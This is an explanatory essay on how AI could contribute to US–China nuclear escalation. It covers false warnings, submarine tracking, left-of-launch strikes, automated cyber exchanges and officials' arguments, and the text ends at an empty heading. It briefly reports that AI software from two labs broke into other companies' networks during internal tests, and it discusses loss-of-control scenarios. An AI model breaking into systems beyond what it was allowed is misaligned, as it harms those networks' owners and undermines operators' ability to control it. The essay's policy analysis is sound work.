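# Doomsday scenarios in defence debates about AI: how officials and technologists describe the risk of escalation between the United States and China

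## What is being warned of, and by whom?

Military commanders, politicians, heads of technology companies, arms-control specialists and Chinese officials have all warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause a catastrophe between the United States and China. They do not all mean the same catastrophe, and they disagree about how to respond. Some want their own country to build military AI faster, while others want both countries to slow down or stop.

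On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publicly resigned. He accused Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

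Ten days later, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a much more mundane use of the technology. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' summary, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources.

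Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that fear of rogue machines had drawn attention away from the ship incident. Protesters were gathering outside Downing Street, and American legislators had proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and, in Senator Bernie Sanders's case, a halt to AI development. A kill switch would not have helped with the ship, because nobody had lost control of the chatbot. It gave a wrong answer and people believed it. Biddle overstates the danger in calling the incident a possible route to human extinction, since a boarding would first have had to lead to a fight, then a war, then a nuclear war. But the complaint does identify a real confusion between losing control of an AI system and believing its wrong answers.

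### Three scenarios

In AI-assisted nuclear war, people use AI to sift sensor data, write intelligence reports or propose targets, and its output leads them into a nuclear war that they would otherwise have avoided. The AI has no aims of its own and does not disobey anyone. It may be wrong, or it may be right but work so fast that nobody has time to check. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) is one recent statement of this fear. It is a speech that Daryl Kimball, the director of this Washington membership organisation, gave to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy. Kimball expects AI to bring a "loss of effective human control" over nuclear decisions. In his account, a president or a general still decides, but the machinery works too fast to leave them enough time for judgement.

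Loss of control, as Coxon and Hubinger understand it, is a different danger, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Biddle recounts a small-scale example: OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. These cases seem to match only half of the definition, because the software did something its operators had not intended, but they found out and were able to report it. Biddle objects that the path from such break-ins to the end of humanity remains vague, with some people imagining a new biological weapon and others a simultaneous attack on all vital infrastructure. This is a fair criticism of the public debate, but it is more a reason to distrust precise probabilities, high or low, than to think that the danger is small.

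A war over the race needs neither a mistaken chatbot nor a disobedient one. Suppose that Beijing or Washington came to believe that the other was close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, has said that the leader in AI will become "ruler of the world". A government that took this literally might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres while it still could. Strategists call this a preventive attack: an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, when no attack by the rival is imminent. What frightens the attacker is the prospect that the technology will work. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind. The warnings about a race concern the narrower sense.)

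These dangers can make one another worse. A race gives developers a reason to cut short their safety tests, which makes loss of control more likely, and a military system that went out of control during a crisis might look to the other side like a deliberate attack. But the dangers need different remedies. Better checks on intelligence reports would make AI-assisted nuclear war less likely but would do nothing about a superintelligence, and a treaty on superintelligence would not change how analysts use chatbots.

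### Some ideas from nuclear strategy

A state with nuclear weapons has to be able to detect an attack, order a launch, and prevent a launch that nobody ordered. The sensors, networks, people and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. When a missile is incoming, a satellite detects the heat of its engine, radars track it, and officers judge whether the signal is real. The president consults advisers and decides how to respond, and an order goes out to the crews, if necessary through aircraft that serve as flying command posts.

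Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and AI could change how those systems process and verify information and present it to the people in charge. In that role, AI would be a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, sorts it or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person.

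The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Non-nuclear uses can still be dangerous. The false report about the Chinese ship came out of intelligence analysis, a long way from any launch order. American policy requires a "human in the loop", a person who must approve every decision to use nuclear weapons, but that rule did not apply to the ship because the decision was whether to board it.

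The other ideas concern why a crisis between nuclear powers might or might not escalate. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. The usual example is a missile submarine hidden at sea, which could still fire after an attacker had destroyed every base on land. When both sides have forces like that, neither gains by striking first during a crisis, a condition strategists call crisis stability. If each side instead had only a few missiles in silos whose location the other knew, each government would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles, and a reason to suspect that the other was thinking the same.

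Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can also be inadvertent, meaning that neither side intended its actions to have that effect. For example, American aircraft might protect their own ships by bombing a Chinese radar that is also used to detect nuclear attacks. Even if the pilots only wanted to win a local fight, the Chinese officers who lost the radar might conclude that the bombing was meant to blind them before a nuclear strike, and put their own forces on alert.

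The security dilemma works more slowly, and in peacetime. One state builds missile defences because it fears an attack. Its rival worries that its own missiles will no longer deter anyone, so it builds more of them. Both states end up less safe, although each acted to protect itself. Military AI easily fits this pattern. American officials may see software that finds targets faster as a precaution, while Chinese officials may see it as a way to hunt down their missile launchers.

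### The speakers and their stakes

Officers in charge of American nuclear forces mostly describe AI as helpful. Kimball's speech quotes two heads of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for those forces. In October 2024 the commander said that advanced AI and data analysis give "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, and in March 2026 the commander's successor called AI "integral" to the command's mission. These officers fear having too little information, too late, and would be blamed for a missed warning. They are also modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the argument that the old equipment is too slow helps to justify the cost.

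Political appointees answer to a president who wants to win the AI race. The Straits Times noted that Donald Trump and some of his key allies oppose drastic curbs on AI development. In February 2026 a senior defence official denied that the Pentagon was considering any policy of handing nuclear decisions to AI. Some officials sound less calm, warning in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* that mishaps with military AI could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations".

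Heads of AI companies sell the technology they warn about. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and in 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Trump and other partners in announcing Stargate, a data-centre venture with a planned investment of 500 billion dollars. Describing AI as powerful enough to decide the fate of nations may attract capital and government support, but it may also attract regulators, so company heads have reasons both to make such claims and to avoid them. Employees are in a different position. Coxon left the industry altogether, and Stanciuc reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. By this account, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe that a competitor will move faster if they stop.

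Arms-control experts cite the danger as a reason for agreements, which their organisations exist to promote. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, considers the risk of nuclear war greater now than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), also published by the association, calls for security agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

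Chinese officials have expressed concern that AI weapons such as drones could start a war by accident. In November 2024, as Scharre and Depp recall, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Yet China's leaders also regard a leading position in AI as critical to future military and economic power. China's nuclear arsenal, though growing, is smaller than the American one, and its companies face American restrictions on the export of advanced chips. When Chinese officials warn about accidents, they can be both sincerely worried and trying to press a stronger rival to hold back.

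### One fear, two remedies

Framing, a concept from communication studies, helps explain how people who share a fear reach such different conclusions. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, condemnation of their "atheistic aggression" was the moral judgement, and American support for the other side was the remedy. A text may contain only some of these four parts.

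The effect can be large even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With that wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the psychologists described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

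Now compare two sentences of the kind that recur in the debate about AI and war.

| | "China will automate first, so we must" | "Neither side can control this, so both must stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The United States falls behind | Both countries come to depend on machines they cannot control |
| Cause | China's drive to automate | The technology itself, and the rivalry that hurries it along |
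| Judgement | Waiting is irresponsible | Going ahead is reckless, whoever does it |
| Remedy | Automate sooner | Stop together |

Someone could switch between wanting to automate first and wanting to stop without becoming any less afraid of military AI, but their assumptions would have to change. The case for automating first depends on the assumptions that China will go ahead whatever the United States does and that a hurried American system would be reliable enough to help. Stopping makes sense only if both governments could agree to it and each could tell whether the other had stopped. Advocates of automating first leave out the possibility that the American system fails, and advocates of stopping leave out the possibility that China's promise is false. Entman thought such omissions were as important as what a frame includes. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, political leaders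 argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone raised negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Arguing about how quickly to automate can likewise keep people from asking whether to automate at all. Entman cautions, though, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

Whether a speaker gains from a warning is a separate question from whether the warning is true. A general who wants money for new warning software may be right that the old software is too slow. Coxon expected people to suspect his motives and wrote, in a line that Biddle quotes, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is decent evidence that he meant it, but not that he is right about the risk. Motive deserves most weight where outsiders have little other evidence, as with Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, which is a personal estimate, and the account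 of the ship, which CNN got from unnamed sources.

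## By what steps could AI turn a crisis into nuclear war?

People would still give the order to launch in an AI-assisted nuclear war, and at least five chains of events could lead them to it. These chains are largely theoretical. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure the effect. It is still possible to lay out each chain and look for its weakest step.

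### Less time to decide

A land-based missile fired from Russia or China would reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. Newer weapons leave less time. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, describes an argument that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones make a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

AI would add to the pressure mainly by speeding up a war fought with ordinary weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A country facing an opponent that fast might fear losing the war, or its leaders, before it had made a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning,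 firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, or give lower-ranking commanders permission in advance to fire. Either policy saves time by removing a check, so if a false report arrived during a crisis, people would have minutes to find a mistake that might take hours to find. Horowitz adds that hurry pushes people towards the quick, intuitive judgements that Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

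Delay can calm a crisis. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of an expert meeting, one speaker argues that diplomacy and other human channels make governments act more slowly and with more restraint. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* retells how the joint chiefs of staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Kennedy instead ordered a blockade and negotiated through back channels, neither of which would have worked in half an hour.

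Faster machines could just as well leave people with more time to decide, rather than less, as these scenarios assume. Suppose that officers need ten minutes to assess a warning and that AI cuts this to two. The president gains eight minutes, as long as nobody responds by demanding an earlier decision. Horowitz considers this a real possibility, since recognizing a launch faster would leave more time to deliberate. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), some participants in an earlier workshop worried that a ready-made analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, and so speed up the whole conflict. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger in a real headquarters.

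The workshop also noted that governments can gain time without AI. A government that is confident its weapons would survive an attack can wait until it knows the attack is real. Whether the weapons can survive may therefore affect how much a leader has to hurry more than the speed of computers does.

### A false warning that people believe

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely showed an American nuclear attack on its way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. "Easily" may be too strong, because Petrov's job was to report, and others would still have had to order a launch. But they would have been deciding in a hurry, with an officer telling them that the attack was real.

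Oko did not use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. A modern system might, and because no collection of recorded nuclear attacks exists, Horowitz expects that developers would have to train it on simulated ones. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, is less worried. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Long notes that the United States has data from many earlier missile launches, and judges the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with that of the present semi-automated system. Both could be right, because data from earlier launches can teach software to recognise a missile but not a nuclear attack in the middle of a war, with an enemy interfering with the sensors.

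An enemy, or a third party hoping to start a fight, could also create the false warning on purpose. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, imagines faked recordings of political or military leaders during a crisis in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He also fears that one flawed model could pass its errors to connected models.

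A false warning becomes dangerous when people act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to report a false warning as a real attack. A military that trusted its software completely might even have abolished the watch officer's post by then.

How far should an officer believe an alarm? The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real system. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks. When nobody is attacking, it gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. If *p* is the chance, before the alarm, that an attack is under way, then Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

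0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.00001(1 − *p*))

The result is easier to see by counting what would happen in 100 million checks.

| | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before the alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Real attacks | 100 | 100,000 |
| Real attacks that set off the alarm | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 9% | about 99% |

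The sensor is the same in both columns and gives about the same number of false alarms. The jump from 9% to 99% comes entirely from the prior, which is the estimated chance of attack before the alarm sounds.

Leaders are right to believe the alarm in a crisis if the crisis really has made an attack a thousand times more likely. But if they only think it has, because they misread a troop movement or believed a faked recording, and the true chance is still one in a million, they will be 99% sure that an alarm is real when about ten out of eleven such alarms are false. AI could therefore do damage well before any alarm by misleading leaders about what the other side intends, which they judge partly from intelligence reports like the false one about the Chinese ship.

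Better sensors would help, though perhaps less than expected. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer in this example, the chance that a quiet-day alarm was real would rise from 9% to about 50%. Leaders who wrongly believed they were in a crisis would still be deceived half the time. Adding a second sensor would help far more if it failed independently of the first, because both would give a false alarm at the same check only once in ten billion checks. But shared software could undermine that independence. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a program at the North American air defence command that combines data from more than 300 sensors and lets operators assess threats faster. A fault in how such software merges data could make hundreds of working sensors appear to agree on something false.

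The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries. This is encouraging, but they were taking a survey of about 12 minutes for a little extra course credit, in conditions very different from a missile alert. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that had worked perfectly for 20 years might therefore be the hardest to doubt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias also depends on the task, the design of the interface and whether users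 have to answer for their decisions.

Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The 1983 case therefore doesn't show that officers should always overrule the machine.

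AI might also correct leaders' beliefs before they act on an alarm. Officials at Rhombus Power, an American company that sells predictive software to the military, say they helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan. The New Republic reports that they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that looked like preparation for nuclear escalation but wasn't. The company is praising its own product, but this use of AI is plausible. In the example above, it would bring a mistaken prior of one in a thousand back towards one in a million.

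### Hidden weapons that an enemy could find

China and Russia carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. They also have missile submarines, as do the United States and Britain. If AI made these weapons easy to find, their owners could no longer count on retaliating after an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide.

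Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how AI might help find submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers. A submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and it may leave a faint wake that satellite radar can detect. Each signal is very weak, but software could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out a pattern that people would miss. Truck-mounted launchers should be easier to find. The United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures for training the software.

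In a crisis, Chinese leaders might believe that American forces have located most of China's launchers. They could fire, or they could wait and perhaps lose the ability to retaliate. Even an attempt to protect the launchers may frighten Washington. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime. To make them hard to hit, a government has to send them out onto the roads, which could look like preparation for an attack.

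Finding most of the weapons, however, is not enough for a disarming strike to make sense. As a hypothetical example, if a country had ten submarines at sea and an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60%. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor could ruin the attacker's country. The attacker would also have to destroy the trucks and missile silos at about the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation.

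Submarines and mobile missiles are also very hard to track and destroy in practice. Seawater blocks radar, and the oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter. A missile truck can move after a satellite sees it and before a weapon arrives. Cheap countermeasures include playing recordings of submarines underwater, building dummy launchers and hanging nets over roads. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how crews operate mobile missiles can keep the missiles safe today, and that studies suggesting otherwise assume the crews will operate them badly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But according to Winter-Levy, it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

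Edward Geist makes a deeper objection in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out the book's two main arguments. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie, and an analyst needs a theory that the data cannot supply to decide which data to ignore. The second, from computer science, is that each additional piece of data has to fit with all the rest. In the worst case, the amount of calculation grows faster than anyone can add computing power, so an answer could come far too late to help someone planning an attack.

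Lin cautions that the worst case may never arise in practice, and that an approximate answer often takes far less calculation. That seems a serious weakness in Geist's argument as applied to ordinary battles, where a roughly correct picture is valuable. It is less of a weakness for an attack on submarines, because the attacker needs to know more than their approximate locations.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's book, describes "fog-of-war machines" that would mislead an enemy with AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. A country can test such tricks against its own submarine in advance, while the enemy can only guess how they work.

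The best argument that AI could let one country disarm another is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a major power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a nuclear missile costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor to stop it costs 10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender spends to stop them. But if AI did most of the engineering and an interceptor cost 100,000 dollars, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI could afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space to stop any missiles that survived.

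Pimpale is right that cost matters, and that a rival without comparable AI might struggle to keep up. But a disarming strike would require several enormous projects to succeed together, and the rival would see the satellites being launched. The laser sensors that could detect a stationary submarine need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down. Countermeasures such as nets and dummy trucks are cheap even without AI. Submarines in particular look safe for now. Still, fear of a disarming strike can be enough to start the escalation. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning well before anyone could carry out such a strike.

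### Attacks on systems that serve two purposes

The Chinese radar in the earlier example of inadvertent escalation served both conventional and nuclear forces. Many satellites and communication networks do too, so an attack meant to win a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

AI could make such an attack more likely by helping officers to choose and strike targets faster than they can find out what each target does. Even the country that owns the networks finds it hard to trace which ones connect to its nuclear forces. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that a huge number of other military networks feed or could feed into them. The boundary between nuclear and other networks is even less clear in some other nuclear states. If the Pentagon has trouble listing every system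 that matters to its own nuclear forces, it is unlikely to have a complete list of China's.

Sometimes the attacker would hit nuclear forces deliberately. Attacks that stop an enemy from firing a missile are called "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a left-to-right timeline. They include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes. The New Republic traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, and reports that the Obama administration used the approach to disrupt North Korean missile tests. General Michael Guetlein has said that left-of-launch attacks will be a core part of Golden Dome, the missile defence project he directs, which is expected to cost 185 billion dollars. Russia and China have objected in a joint statement that the project encourages the development of ways to destroy missiles before launch.

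AI could help to predict a launch and find the equipment to disable. Suppose that during a fight over Taiwan, software predicts that China is about to fire a nuclear missile, and American forces disable the launcher. They may have saved a city, but if the prediction was wrong, they have attacked the nuclear forces of a country that was not about to use them. Rare events are hard to predict, for the same reason that most quiet-day alarms in the earlier example were false. The New Republic reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. Those predictions covered many kinds of event, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the software would predict nuclear launches, but a 78% success rate would be far too low for them.

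Preparing a cyberattack is risky even if nobody carries it out. Winter-Levy explains that the attackers would probably need to stay inside the enemy's command network for a long time. If the enemy discovered them during a crisis, it would have to guess whether they were there to spy or to stop it from retaliating.

An attack on these systems may not lead to nuclear retaliation. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Kimball offers this as a warning, but the war ended without nuclear use, so it also shows that governments can respond to such an attack with restraint. Horowitz adds that nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, though this argument is weaker when conventional and nuclear forces share their command systems. AI might also prevent some mistakes. In 1999 American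 aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, and Long thinks AI analysis of satellite images may reduce the risk of such errors.

The public evidence on how far AI has already entered left-of-launch planning is weak. The New Republic relies partly on job advertisements, including one for an AI engineer at US Strategic Command. The advertisements show that the command and its contractors want AI specialists, but not that anyone is using AI to plan attacks on Chinese missiles.

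### Machines that react to machines

Computer defences have to work quickly, since an intruder can do harm before a person has read the alert. A military might therefore let software respond without human approval. Suppose an intruder takes over a server belonging to an American satellite operator and uses it to attack a Chinese network. Chinese software detects the attack and disables the server. American software treats the loss of the server as an attack and disables several Chinese machines in return. After a few such exchanges, both countries have lost communications that their armed forces rely on, and officials still do not know how the exchanges started.

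This hypothetical case fits a general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information can interact to cause escalation without any AI deciding to start a conflict. Each program might do exactly what its designers intended. Testing one alone would not reveal the problem, because the harm comes from its interaction with a rival's software, which its own designers have never seen.

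The chain of events depends on governments letting defensive software act outside its own networks, which they do not have to do. A program that only disconnects the machines it protects could cause a nuisance, but it could not exchange attacks with anyone. Even if such an exchange happened, someone would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons in response to a computer failure. Horowitz argues that leaders want to keep control over escalation and so have strong reasons not to limit their own choices. Winter-Levy expects nuclear command networks to be among a state's best protected, with several separate networks running different software.

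These are good reasons to think that a cyber exchange would not lead straight to a launch, but it could still make one more likely indirectly. Leaders who had just lost contact with a satellite during a crisis would probably think an attack more likely, and would then be readier to believe the next alarm. Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

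This chain has the least evidence for or against it of the five. AI may strengthen defences as well as attacks, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges. Software that helps an attacker find a weakness in a network can also help the network's owner repair it first.

### Could AI make deterrence more stable?

AI could also reduce nuclear risks. Long suggests that it could reroute messages when an attack has damaged the communication network, which would reassure leaders that they could wait and still be able to give orders later. Shanahan expects it to help inspectors verify arms control agreements and to make warheads safer to store and handle. Both would rule out other uses or approach them with great caution, so it makes sense to judge each use separately.

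Horowitz argues that a country's choices will depend mostly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A government may accept a risky system if it doubts that it can retaliate, but has little to gain from one if it is sure it can. The Soviet Union is the best historical example. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order. Long explains that they also had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate the decision. They built a semi-automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if they were killed. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

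Perimeter was arguably stabilising, because leaders who were certain of retaliation had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But it gave them that certainty by moving the decision away from the leadership at the moment when reliable information would be hardest to get. Nuclear-armed drones involve a similar trade-off. They could stay at sea or in the air for months and would be hard to destroy all at once, but nobody would be on board to notice that something had gone wrong.

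Trust in the technology may also change over time. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much while it is fashionable, and then, after some failures, to trust it too little even once it has improved. Ideally, people's confidence would match the system's performance. This is harder to achieve with a nuclear warning system than with software that people use every day and can see fail, because the warning system almost never faces the event it is meant to detect.

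Some of the stabilising uses of AI also work against each other. If China used AI to create false signals and hide its launchers, its leaders would have less reason to fire early, but the false signals could confuse the warning systems the United States needs to recognise that China is not attacking. Better tracking might prevent a false alarm by giving Washington a more accurate picture of what Chinese forces were doing, while making Beijing more afraid of losing its weapons. The resulting security dilemma also involves Russia. In 2020 the United States, China and Russia were all increasing their spending on the search for mobile missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020).

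## How do military officials justify AI in and around nuclear command?

American officials want AI to do much of the work around a nuclear launch decision, such as sorting sensor data, drafting plans and routing messages, while a person decides whether to launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

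Officials support this position by arguing that officers have more data than they can read, and that China and Russia will use AI whatever the United States does. Only the argument about rivals makes adoption urgent. The argument about workload would be just as strong if no other country had AI, and it leaves time to test each tool.

### What Strategic Command wants

Cotton explained the workload argument in November 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), quotes Cotton describing "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" because nobody has time to use them. Cotton said that if the president wanted something done, it would be better to offer options after a couple of minutes than after a couple of hours. Cotton also denied that an earlier speech had called for AI to make nuclear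 decisions, as some people had understood it, and promised that Strategic Command would never have a WOPR, the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) needs modernizing. It consists of more than 200 separate systems, many of them decades old. Cotton compared old weapon systems to a 1960s car, which cannot diagnose its own faults as a new car can, and thought the same was true of NC3. This is a good argument for new equipment but only a partial one for AI, because ordinary modern electronics would bring much of the benefit.

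American doctrine, as Shanahan sets it out, divides nuclear command into five functions. Officials have suggested some use of AI in every one.

| Function | What it involves | What officials want from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, maintaining and supplying the forces | Track which forces are ready; help with maintenance and logistics |
| Situation monitoring | Watching forces, possible targets and world events | Sort reconnaissance data and flag changes |
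| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Produce options in minutes |
| Decision-making | Assessing a situation and consulting on whether to use the weapons | Support the people who decide |
| Force direction | Sending orders to launch or to stop | Get the orders through quickly and securely |

Officials vary in how much human involvement they promise. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials want people to be in the loop, or at least on it. A person on the loop watches the machine and can step in to stop it, but does not approve each action in advance, which is a weaker safeguard when there are only minutes to notice a mistake. The same officials insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, so the looser arrangement presumably applies to supporting work.

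Planning deserves more attention than it gets. A president who receives three options in two minutes still chooses among them, but people or software have already discarded the other options and estimated where each of the three would lead. If software did this and made a mistake, the president might see only a confident forecast, with no sign that software had produced it. Shanahan fears that leaders will not know AI has shaped their picture of a crisis, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would take little effort, and the only good objection seems to be that it may tell leaders little in a few years, if every such assessment uses generative AI by then.

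In September 2025, Shanahan also judged large language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then and may no longer be too brittle, but it is still hard to see how they reach their answers. Shanahan worries even more about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because giving an advanced agent a job is much easier than enforcing a list of things it must not do.

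The official case is vague. 404 Media complained that Cotton's October 2024 speech relied on buzzwords and didn't explain how the military would use the technology. The complaint is fair, because Cotton's phrase "decision support tools" could describe a program that summarises weather reports or one that ranks targets for a nuclear strike.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has put more emphasis on competition with rivals. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before confirmation, he promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for keeping NC3 working and wrote that "we must innovate at a faster pace than our adversaries". As commander, he told an intelligence conference that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for military purposes would gain a "profound,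 possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. In the same speech, he called for AI that preserves human judgement and reduces the risk of miscalculation.

Correll's command is dealing with several major changes at once. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that the Pentagon is replacing its nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles while modernising NC3 and bringing in AI. Each project may be sensible, but doing them all together makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

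### Which rules apply?

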